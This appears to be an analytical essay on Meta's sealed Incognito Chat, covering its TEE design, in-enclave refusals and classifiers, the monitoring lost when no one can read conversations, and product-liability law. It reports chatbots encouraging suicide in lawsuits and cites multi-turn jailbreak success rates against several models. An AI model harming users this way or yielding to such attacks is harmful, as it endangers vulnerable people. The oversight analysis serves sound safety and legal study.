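# Judging an AI model's safety from its design when no one can read its conversations

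## How a chatbot's conversations become unreadable, and what that removes

Most AI chatbots run on servers owned by the company that offers them. A user's question arrives there as plain text, a large language model writes an answer, and the company can store, read and act on both. That makes the chatbot a *readable service*, even if no one at the company reads the conversations. A *sealed service* is one whose provider is technically unable to read the conversations. A developer, auditor, regulator or court judging the safety of a sealed service must rely mostly on its design: how the company trained the model, what the model declines to do, how the company set its filters, and how the system performed in tests before release.

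Meta announced a service of this kind, Incognito Chat, on 13 May 2026, for WhatsApp and its separate Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". The change matters most inside WhatsApp. Messages between two people there were already end-to-end encrypted, but questions to Meta's chatbot reached Meta's servers in readable form, as *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) points out. The new mode handles only text and requires users to confirm their age, according to *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026). The rollout was still under way in August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

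### The path of one message

Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system that Meta first built to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. Its central component is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a server that processes data without letting the server's owner see it. The fullest description is Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

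Suppose a user types a question about a medicine. The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, a token proving that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by an outside company, Fastly. The relay strips off the phone's network address before forwarding the request, so Fastly knows who is connecting but cannot decrypt anything, while Meta's gateway picks a server without knowing whom it is for. (For some features the later traffic goes straight to the chosen server, and Meta may then see the network address.)

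Before sending the question, the phone checks the machine at the other end through *attestation*, in which the hardware supplies a signed statement identifying exactly which software is running. The phone sends a random number. Software in the TEE creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and a security processor on the AMD chip signs a report containing digital fingerprints of the public key and the machine's code. The phone verifies that signature against an AMD key built into the app. It also checks that its random number has come back, which rules out the replay of an old report. Finally, it confirms that another outside company, Cloudflare, has logged the same software fingerprints. If any check fails, the phone does not send the question.

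If all of them pass, the phone encrypts the question with a key that only it and the chosen TEE hold. Inside the TEE, a program called the orchestrator decrypts the question and sends it over further attested connections to the models that will handle it. One model writes the answer. Christakis and Swire identify it as Muse Spark, the model behind Meta AI generally. Other models may classify the text. The orchestrator encrypts the result and returns it to the phone. It has no database and writes no messages to storage, so the phone must resend the whole conversation with each new question. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and, according to TechRepublic, also removes the context.

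Web search is an exception, because it sends fragments of some conversations to Meta, reworded by the model. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta caps each query at 100 characters, allows at most five per prompt, does not link them to the user's identity, and lets users turn search off.

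### Refusals and filters inside the enclave

In a *refusal*, a model declines to do some or all of what a user asks. Developers train this behaviour into the model itself. A *safety classifier* is a separate model that scores a prompt or a response for harmfulness and can block it. The *threshold* is the score above which the classifier acts.

Any such filter lets some harmful conversations through (*misses*) and blocks some harmless ones (*false refusals*). Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a *base rate* of one in a thousand. If the filter stops 900 of them and also blocks 2 percent of the 999,000 harmless ones, it has 100 misses and 19,980 false refusals. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but adds false refusals.

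Meta says that Incognito Chat has both layers of protection in some form. Chan reports that Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that Incognito Chat will "steer the user towards helpful information if it can", then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely". In a BBC story that MyJoyOnline reprinted, Cathcart said the guardrails would err on the side of caution by refusing requests that someone could interpret as harmful or illegal. Meta has thus accepted more false refusals in return for fewer misses.

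Meta cannot observe how that choice works out. The model and the classifiers receive the full conversation, but a refusal leaves the TEE encrypted like any other answer. Meta's staff see neither the prompt nor the classifier's score. The white paper's design also hides the amount of traffic between the orchestrator and the classifiers, because a change in volume could reveal a classifier's output.

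The classifiers that run there now are hard to identify. Christakis and Swire list Llama Guard 2, which checks prompts and responses for harmful content; Llama Code Shield, which looks for insecure code; and CyberSec Eval 2. Their list comes from a 2024 Meta page about its Llama 3 models, but Meta AI has since moved to Muse Spark. CyberSec Eval 2 also looks out of place on the list, since it is a set of tests for measuring a model, not a filter for live messages.

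Somewhat better evidence comes from the message-summary feature, a different product with a different main model, which the security firm NCC Group audited in 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes an "Output Guard LLM", a second language model in its own TEE that checks whether each summary complies with Meta's standards. CyberInsider reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the summaries and a separate internal model filtered content.

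The October 2026 white paper names no classifier for Incognito Chat itself. Among the files whose fingerprints go into the Cloudflare log, Meta lists "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database", but it keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) private. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that filters with definite thresholds exist. Only Meta can say which models apply those thresholds and how often they err, and it would need tests to determine the error rate.

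### Other routes to the same blindness

Running a model in a TEE is one way a developer can become unable to see what the model does. The simplest alternative is to run the model on the user's own device. WhatsApp's Scam Alert works this way (Meta, 2026). It classifies messages entirely on the phone, and no message content leaves the phone for that purpose. Meta does collect anonymous totals of how many warnings appeared and what users did next, with enough statistical noise to hide any one person's contribution. A provider that cannot read messages can therefore still learn how often a filter fires, if it builds the system to report that.

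Open-weight models are a second route. The developer of a model such as Llama 3 8B Instruct publishes its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer never receives the conversations, although whoever hosts the copy may well be able to read them. The host can also leave out the classifiers or retrain the model to refuse less, which a WhatsApp user cannot do with Incognito Chat.

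Business and government customers can also put their conversations out of the developer's reach. Some install the model on a closed network with no connection to the developer. The customer can then monitor its own staff, but the developer learns only what the customer chooses to share. Others sign zero data retention contracts, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as the model has responded, leaving nothing to review later. This arrangement relies on the provider's promise, because the text still passes through its servers in readable form. While it is there, automated filters can act on it and count what they block.

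Several companies offer consumers "temporary" chats, which also rest on a promise, but a weaker one. Christakis and Swire explain that OpenAI receives ChatGPT's temporary chats in plain text, can moderate them, and may keep them for up to thirty days for safety monitoring, during which a court can order the company to hand them over. A company that only promises not to read chats can change its policy, or make an exception in an emergency, without changing its software. To read Incognito Chat conversations, Meta would have to alter code whose fingerprint every phone checks.

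Meta's inability to read the conversations depends on the chips, on the code, and on Fastly and Cloudflare not colluding with Meta. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several pre-launch flaws that broke the privacy model, all of which Meta patched. An undiscovered flaw would not help anyone judge the model's safety, because even if an attacker could use it to read conversations, the provider's safety team still would not have them.

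### What a readable service does with conversations

When a company can read its chatbot's conversations, a human reviewer can look at an exchange that a classifier has flagged and decide whether the classifier was right. If the user was seeking help with something dangerous, the company may ban the account, and if there seems to be a real threat to someone, it may refer the case to the police. Analysts also search the conversations for kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to test for, and engineers use them to retrain the model and its filters. The company can also estimate the number of misses and false refusals from reviewers' verdicts on a sample of conversations.

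The table sets out what becomes of each function in a service built like Incognito Chat.

| Function | What it requires | After sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, or steering the user to help | The model has the conversation | Survives inside the TEE |
| Blocking by classifier | The classifier has the conversation | Survives, but staff cannot see the results |
| Cutting off a persistent user | A record of earlier attempts | Survives within a session |
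| Human review | Staff can read the exchange | Lost, unless the user reports it |
| Account bans | A link between conversation and account | Lost for anything said in the chat |
| Referral to police or emergency services | Knowledge of the threat and of who made it | Lost |
| Finding new kinds of misuse | A search across many conversations | Lost; testers and outside reports remain |
| Retraining on real use | Stored conversations | Lost; public, licensed and synthetic data remain |
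| Measuring error rates | A sample of real exchanges with human verdicts | Lost |

Christakis and Swire say that a temporary block on a user who keeps trying to get round the safeguards can operate entirely inside the enclave. That seems right within one session, because the phone resends the history with every question, so a model or classifier can detect that the user has tried the same forbidden request six times. That history is gone once the session ends, so a longer block would need a record somewhere else, perhaps on the phone or attached to the anonymous credential.

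A service that cannot read its conversations loses the ability to estimate its filter's error rates. In the example of a million conversations, a service that could read them could have reviewers check a few thousand exchanges that the filter passed and a few thousand that it blocked, then estimate the 100 misses and the 19,980 false refusals. Finding the misses would take a lot of reading because they are so rare. Meta has none of these figures for Incognito Chat. As the white paper describes the system, Meta also lacks the total number of blocks and cannot learn the base rate it would need to calculate the other figures.

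Meta writes of its testing programme, "Because no evaluation is exhaustive, we also monitor live traffic". Monitoring also counted towards Meta's decision that its current model was fit for release. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated two weeks before the launch of Incognito Chat, Meta rated the model as likely "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" after them. The safeguards it lists are refusals, mechanisms to detect and deter persistent malicious use, and monitoring of long-term behaviour for potential threat actors. Refusals work just as well in a TEE, but it is hard to see how Meta could monitor long-term behaviour in a service that keeps no conversations and does not know who is asking. Unless Meta has a substitute, the "moderate or lower" rating needs a separate argument before anyone applies it to Incognito Chat.

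Meta can partly make up for not reading the sealed conversations, because it still runs Meta AI in readable form elsewhere and can apply what its staff learn there to the next version of the sealed model. A company offering only a sealed service could not do this. How much it helps depends on whether people ask the same things in both places. Meta offers Incognito Chat for questions that people hesitate to ask when someone might be watching, so the readable conversations are probably a poor sample of the sealed ones.

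### The dispute over sealing

Moxie Marlinspike, a founder of the encrypted messenger Signal who has since built a sealed chatbot called Confer, argues for sealing conversations because people think aloud to chatbots much as they would in a private journal, and a conversation that feels private ought to be private. Barczentewicz makes a legal argument for sealing in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*. Stored conversations are open to court orders, as OpenAI found in its litigation with the New York Times, and disclosure could expose intimate fragments of millions of people's conversations out of context. People who don't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may also not ask, and European fundamental-rights law gives real weight to that lost access to information. Barczentewicz has some sympathy for a legal privilege covering conversations with an AI, like the confidentiality that certain professions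 owe, but thinks the strongest case for one needs a technical guarantee and not just a provider's word.

Christakis and Swire also argue that a readable service burdens everyone for the sake of a small number of cases, many of which would leave traces elsewhere. Almost all users are of no interest to any investigator, and police who cannot read a sealed chat still have location records, device data, cloud backups and much else.

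Unreadable conversations also raise a worry about accountability. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey University, told the BBC that what people ask an AI should remain private, but that this means putting "a great deal of trust" in the chatbot not to mislead them. If a chatbot encourages someone towards suicide in an Incognito chat, the messages disappear, and neither the user nor Meta can retrieve them. OpenAI and Google already face wrongful-death suits, according to the BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline. After an Incognito chat, a bereaved family might have no evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and a provider that didn't know what it wrote may also be harder to hold liable.

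The comparison with encrypted messaging only partly answers this, because a messaging company carries text its users write, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. Christakis and Swire concede that ordinary encryption has no real parallel to a provider generating content it cannot inspect. They also accept that filters fail on ambiguous requests, fictional framings that hide a real intent, and manipulation spread over many turns. Muse Spark is measurably weak against the last of these. In tests Meta published, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against it 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Those tests covered the model alone, not Incognito Chat with its filters. Still, on a service whose conversations can be read, a reviewer might at least notice such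 an attack afterwards.

Much of this depends on how much harm providers prevent by reading conversations, and neither side gives a figure. OpenAI has referred some users to the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case of February 2026, now the subject of wrongful-death suits, it could read the conversations and, controversially, made no referral. If reviewers usually catch dangerous users, sealing conversations to protect everyone else's privacy allows injuries and deaths that review would have prevented. Sealing gives up little protection if reviewers usually miss those users, though it still destroys the evidence.

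Christakis argues that whether a company should be able to read a chatbot's conversations depends on the product the chatbot is part of. WhatsApp has already promised users that it cannot read their messages, and a chatbot whose conversations it can read weakens that promise. The maker of a standalone product such as ChatGPT has made no such promise, so it is freer to choose. Meta's conduct roughly fits this argument. In the month it launched Incognito Chat, it withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. Meta said that few people used it, though some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

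Some privacy advocates have the opposite concern and doubt that Incognito Chat is private enough. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, questions whether server-side TEEs solve the problem and finds AI that runs entirely on the device less concerning. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the technologist who writes as dkg calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and wants any AI in a private chat to run on the user's own hardware. Running the AI there would protect users better against Meta, but Meta would still know no more about what its model tells people, and the filters would be on a device that the user controls.

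## The design-defect test applied to a chatbot nobody monitors

Product liability law lets a person injured by a product recover damages from the company that made or sold it. Lawyers distinguish a manufacturing defect, such as one badly welded bicycle frame, from a *design defect*, which is a flaw in the product's design and so in every unit made to it. A sealed chatbot's design consists mostly of its training, its filters and their thresholds, which the provider sets before anyone uses it. The decision to seal the conversations is also part of the design, so a plaintiff can challenge it too.

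### How courts decide that a design is defective

Many American courts take their tests from the *Restatements*, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, practising lawyers and academics. State courts can adopt, change or ignore them. Under section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a commercial seller is liable for physical harm from a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous to its user, even if the seller took all possible care. According to an official comment, the product must be more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given the knowledge common in the community. Lawyers call this the consumer-expectations test.

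The consumer-expectations test works best where ordinary people have settled expectations. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about a car whose floor crumpled into the driver's ankles in a collision, the California Supreme Court confined the test to cases where users can judge a product's minimum safety from everyday experience. For technical questions, it called for weighing risks against benefits. Chatbots raise both kinds of question. Most people would expect a chatbot not to help a teenager plan a suicide, but hardly anyone has expectations about what share of disguised weapons questions a classifier should catch.

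The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) replaced the consumer-expectations test for design defects with a risk-utility test. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a feasible one with an acceptable cost, would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff normally has to propose the alternative, usually through an expert. The court then weighs how the change would have affected the product's price, usefulness and other risks.

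California plaintiffs have an easier task because of *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a worker injured while operating a high-lift loader. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court shifted the burden because evidence about feasibility and cost is mostly technical and mostly in the manufacturer's hands. That reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a chatbot whose thresholds and system prompts only the provider has seen.

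The weighing rests on a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. A precaution is due when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so courts in practice compare the burden with the *fall* in expected loss. Suppose that a change to a chatbot would cost $2 million a year, including the annoyance to users, and would cut the expected number of serious injuries from 0.5 to 0.3 a year. If each injury is a loss of $12 million, the change saves 0.2 × $12 million, or $2.4 million a year, and the provider should have made it. If the change prevented only half as many injuries, it would save $1.2 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable.

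In that calculation, P is the probability a reasonable designer would have estimated beforehand, across all users, so the result doesn't depend on what the provider knew about the conversation that went wrong. An official comment to section 2 of the Third Restatement also treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing before sale would have revealed. A sealed provider therefore can't excuse a failure by saying its staff never saw the conversation, if competent testers would have found the same failure before release.

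### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies only to products, and chatbot companies argue that they sell a service. The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May 2025. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the company, its founders and Google.

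Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. The *Garcia* order cites cases where other courts refused to apply strict liability to a video game and to Dungeons & Dragons books. But some courts separate an app from the ideas it conveys. When a plaintiff claimed that Lyft's app had distracted a driver, a Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself. The *Garcia* court likewise treated Character.AI as a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The mother had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. In the court's view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of those alleged defects.

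*Garcia* is one trial court's refusal to dismiss a complaint, at a stage where the judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practice guide, treats it as confirming that courts are extending a design-centred analysis from social media to standalone AI systems, which is a lot to conclude from such an early ruling. Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet litigation, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that interim wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The court refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University. Christakis and Swire report that the parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested the ruling.

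The distinction between app and expression is also hard to apply to a language model, because a chatbot generates its words from weights the developer trained, whereas a game's writers choose its words. A sentence encouraging suicide could count as expression or as the foreseeable result of a training decision. The judge did not resolve this, and at that stage was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Missing age checks and filters are plainly matters of design. Since anyone can confirm that they are missing without reading a conversation, they are probably the safest ground for a claim against a service whose conversations no one can read.

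California's courts may divide the claims differently. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), the judge rejected strict product liability for social media platforms but let negligence claims go forward. A federal judge in the parallel national litigation was more willing to treat particular platform functions as products. A plaintiff who pleads both strict liability and negligent design can fail to show that the software is a product and still have a negligence case, in which the jury makes something close to Hand's comparison.

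The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege design defect and failure to warn in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They bring each claim under both strict liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, explains that they rely on consumer expectations. They also point to an alternative design that OpenAI already had. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that blocking was infeasible, though it could still argue that blocking is less suitable for conversations with a distressed teenager than for copyright requests.

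*Raine* is still pending. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the San Francisco court coordinated it with eleven other suits in February 2026. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April the judge in a separate federal case over two deaths declined to wait for the state proceedings. That decision was about timing and did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

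OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises the company's argument that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one". An assessor should treat the question of whether ChatGPT is a product as open, with *Garcia* as persuasive authority for one answer.

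### "No knowledge, no liability"

Under the heading "No knowledge, no liability", Christakis and Swire argue that recent suits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known, so a company that watches its users closely builds a record that future plaintiffs can use against it. A company that cannot read the conversations has no such record. They conclude that sealing conversations may reduce liability substantially, and that accountability has to move to the design phase, when the provider sets the criteria for its classifiers and refusals.

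The Tumbler Ridge litigation is an example. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but the shooter opened another, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims and families began suing in California federal court on 29 April, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* later counted 37 claims. The province joined them in September, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

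Nobody could make that allegation about a sealed service, because its staff would have had nothing to flag. Nor could anyone easily claim negligent entrustment, which means supplying a dangerous thing to a person the supplier had reason to think would misuse it. That is the first claim in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), ahead of negligence and design defect. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues in one of the Florida cases that it could not have known what the shooter planned. Plaintiffs can dispute that because OpenAI had the conversations on its servers, but the same argument from Meta about an Incognito chat would be true.

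The table sets out how far each type of claim depends on knowledge.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about knowledge | Effect of sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent failure to alert police | The company knew, or should have known, of a particular threat | Nearly eliminates the claim |
| Negligent entrustment | The company had reason to think this user dangerous | Nearly eliminates it, unless a warning came from outside the chat |
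| Design defect, consumer expectations | Nothing | Leaves the claim, but removes evidence of what happened |
| Design defect, risk-utility | The kind of risk was foreseeable | The same |
| Negligent design | A reasonable maker would have foreseen the risk | The same |
| Failure to warn at release | The risk was known or knowable then | The same |
| Failure to warn after release | The company later learned, or should have learned, of the risk | Weakens the claim, since the company learns less |

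Christakis and Swire are therefore right about the top two rows, and they accept that plaintiffs could still argue that a provider should have known enough to act. Their account of accountability "moving" is less exact, because plaintiffs were already making design claims when providers could read everything. The Raines, for example, led with design defect. Even in the Tumbler Ridge cases, the judge described ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue", according to CP24. Sealing conversations removes the claims about what the company did with its knowledge and leaves the design claims.

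For those claims, general foreseeability is usually enough. In *Garcia* the defendants argued that they owed the boy no duty because they had no special relationship with him. The court agreed that they had no custody or control over him, but under Florida law anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm and can control it has a duty to reduce it. The complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the app's inherent risks, and none of that alleged knowledge came from watching his conversations. Some of it dated from years before he downloaded the app, when Google employees worried that people would read too much meaning into a model's text.

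Meta would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the corresponding risks of Incognito Chat. It has published tests in which multi-turn attacks often succeeded against the underlying model, it runs the same model elsewhere in conversations it can read, and the lawsuits against its competitors are public. Meta can also control the risk through training and filters, but only in advance.

A plaintiff might also accuse the company of deliberately keeping itself ignorant. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This argument looks weak unless internal documents show that Meta sealed conversations to escape liability. Sealing them is deliberate, but a company that expects *some* users to be dangerous does not believe that any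 particular one probably is, and Meta can point to a real privacy purpose.

### Proving a defect without the conversation

Even when sealing conversations leaves a claim intact, it removes the best evidence for both sides. OpenAI's answer in *Raine* relied on "a full reading of his chat history". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI fought to keep the chat logs secret, but on 3 December 2026 the judge ordered their release, except for material on weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. A family suing over an Incognito chat would have no such logs, and Meta would have no record of the times its model had behaved well.

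The lack of conversation records probably hurts plaintiffs more than defendants, since plaintiffs ordinarily have to prove that the defect caused the harm. American courts penalise a party that loses evidence it had a duty to keep, but they don't generally require a company to create records. The surviving evidence comes from the user, perhaps as screenshots, an exchange the user reported or things the user told other people. An expert could also put similar questions to a preserved copy of the same model and filters and measure how often they fail. That would be good evidence about the design, but it would not establish what the model wrote in the user's conversation, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

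Under Section 3 of the Third Restatement, a court may infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and other causes were not solely responsible. The usual example is a new machine that suddenly catches fire. Suicides and shootings have many causes and happened long before chatbots, so a court could rarely infer a defect from the event alone. The inference is more plausible if part of the conversation survives. For example, if a screenshot shows a chatbot recommending a lethal dose of a common medicine, a jury could infer a defect without knowing which stage of training failed.

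A provider's duties also continue after sale. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller must issue a warning if a reasonable person in its position would do so. That depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know of the risk;
- it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning;
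- the risk is great enough to justify the burden.

Sealing affects these conditions unequally. It makes Meta much less likely to learn of the risk, but Meta can still warn every user of Incognito Chat through the app without knowing who has asked about what. An official comment to section 10 says that constant monitoring of products in the field is usually too burdensome to require, which favours a sealed provider. But reasonable grounds to suspect a hidden danger can create a duty to investigate, and courts have traditionally expected makers of prescription drugs to keep testing and monitoring them after sale. If user reports or outside researchers brought Meta evidence of a dangerous failure, it would have to investigate, and being unable to read the chats would not excuse it from testing the model.

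### Whether sealing can itself be the defect

New Mexico used Meta's 2023 decision to add end-to-end encryption to Facebook Messenger as key evidence in its case against the company, according to the technology writer Mike Masnick, whom the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption* (2026). The state argued that predators used Messenger to groom children and exchange abuse material, and that encryption made it harder for police to get evidence of those crimes. Masnick objects that if courts treat such design choices as grounds for liability, companies will have a reason to avoid encryption, even though it protects everybody else.

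The case is a weaker precedent for a design-defect claim than it may look. New Mexico sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law, and encryption was only one piece of evidence, so the ruling does not establish that encryption is a defect under section 2(b). It does show that a state can argue in court that a privacy feature is a harmful choice. States are also suing over chatbots. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced against OpenAI in October. Many of the accusations resemble claims that Meta settled in August. A state challenging a company's general practices may depend less on any one user's transcript than a bereaved family does.

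Under section 2(b), a plaintiff who claims that sealing conversations is a design defect would have to propose an alternative, most obviously the same chatbot with readable conversations. The court would weigh the injuries that human review would have prevented, for which nobody has a good figure, against the loss of privacy for every user. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* says Incognito Chat is valuable because of the limits on what Meta can know, earn from and hand over. The plaintiff would also have to show that monitoring would have prevented this particular injury. Tumbler Ridge would be hard to use as evidence for that, because the shooting happened even though the service's conversations were readable, staff had raised a warning and the account had been banned.

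Meta could add that a readable chatbot is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to judge a Volkswagen microbus by the crash protection of an ordinary car, because the short front end gave the microbus its space. Users who open an incognito mode have likewise chosen it because no one else can read their conversations, and they can still use the readable Meta AI. That defence is less persuasive when the victim is someone other than the user. A person whom a user attacks never chose the private mode and doesn't benefit from the user's expectation of privacy.

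A more promising claim would accept that conversations are sealed and challenge the provider's failure to add other safeguards. A plaintiff could argue that Incognito Chat should have had anonymous counters like those in WhatsApp's Scam Alert, a stricter filter for conversations about suicide, or a simple way to send an exchange to a reviewer. These changes would reduce users' privacy only slightly, so the provider would need another reason for omitting them. In California, once the plaintiff had shown that the design caused the injury, the provider would bear the burden of justifying the design. On present evidence, sealing conversations is unlikely to make a chatbot defective by itself, but a provider that does so without adding other safeguards takes a larger legal risk.

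### The European directive

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. Incognito Chat launched in May, so the version released then stays under the 1985 rules. A later version that substantially changes the service may well count as a new product.

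The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, a question American courts are still arguing over. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking account of foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was at fault or knew anything. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

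The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, which leaves a gap resembling the line in *Garcia*. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021) that a newspaper was not a defective product for advising readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the columnist had meant minutes. A chatbot company could say that bad advice from its model is information too. A claimant could reply that a chatbot generates its advice, while a newspaper only carries it, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction of the software. National courts will have to decide, but the claimant's argument seems stronger where the provider trained the model and set its filters for exactly that kind of question.

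The rules on evidence matter most to a sealed service. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Meta never had a transcript of the conversation, so failing to produce one should not trigger that presumption. Withholding its test results, classifier thresholds, training records or internal debates about the design would trigger it, because Meta does have those.

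Two further presumptions may fill part of the gap. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A family with no transcript would struggle to prove its case, but more because of how the service handles records than because of technical complexity, and it is unclear whether courts will treat that difficulty as excessive. The family would still need evidence that a defect is likely, such as tests in which the same model failed in similar conversations.

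The directive also makes the provider responsible for updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software still under its control, or from a missing update needed to keep the product safe. Meta runs Incognito Chat on its own servers and can replace the model at any time, so it keeps control even though it cannot see the conversations. Unless national law removes this defence, a provider can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That standard is objective, so a provider cannot rely on its inability to read its own chats if other researchers could have found the problem.

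### Whether courts can judge these designs at all

James Henderson, an American law professor, argued in *Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices* (1973) that courts are badly suited to second-guessing engineers. A design involves many interdependent decisions, so changing one alters the right answer for all the others. Henderson, following the legal theorist Lon Fuller, called this a polycentric problem. A lawsuit concentrates on the element that injured one person, and the jury sees that victim but not the people a different design would have harmed or inconvenienced.

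Chatbot filters fit this description well. A lower threshold for blocking conversations about suicide might have stopped one dangerous exchange but also cut off thousands of people who wanted to talk about a bereavement. Some of those people might have come to harm as a result, but they will not be in court. For a sealed service, the jury could compare only estimates from tests, which strengthens Henderson's objection.

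Henderson later supplied much of the answer when he and Aaron Twerski drafted the Third Restatement, which requires proof of a reasonable alternative design. This requirement greatly narrows the court's job, because the jury compares the chatbot on sale with a version that has one specified change and doesn't have to design a chatbot itself. The defendant can present evidence about the people the change would have hurt. Courts already do similar work in cases about medicines and aircraft. If they refused to do it for chatbots, no one would review the maker's judgement where regulators had set no standard.

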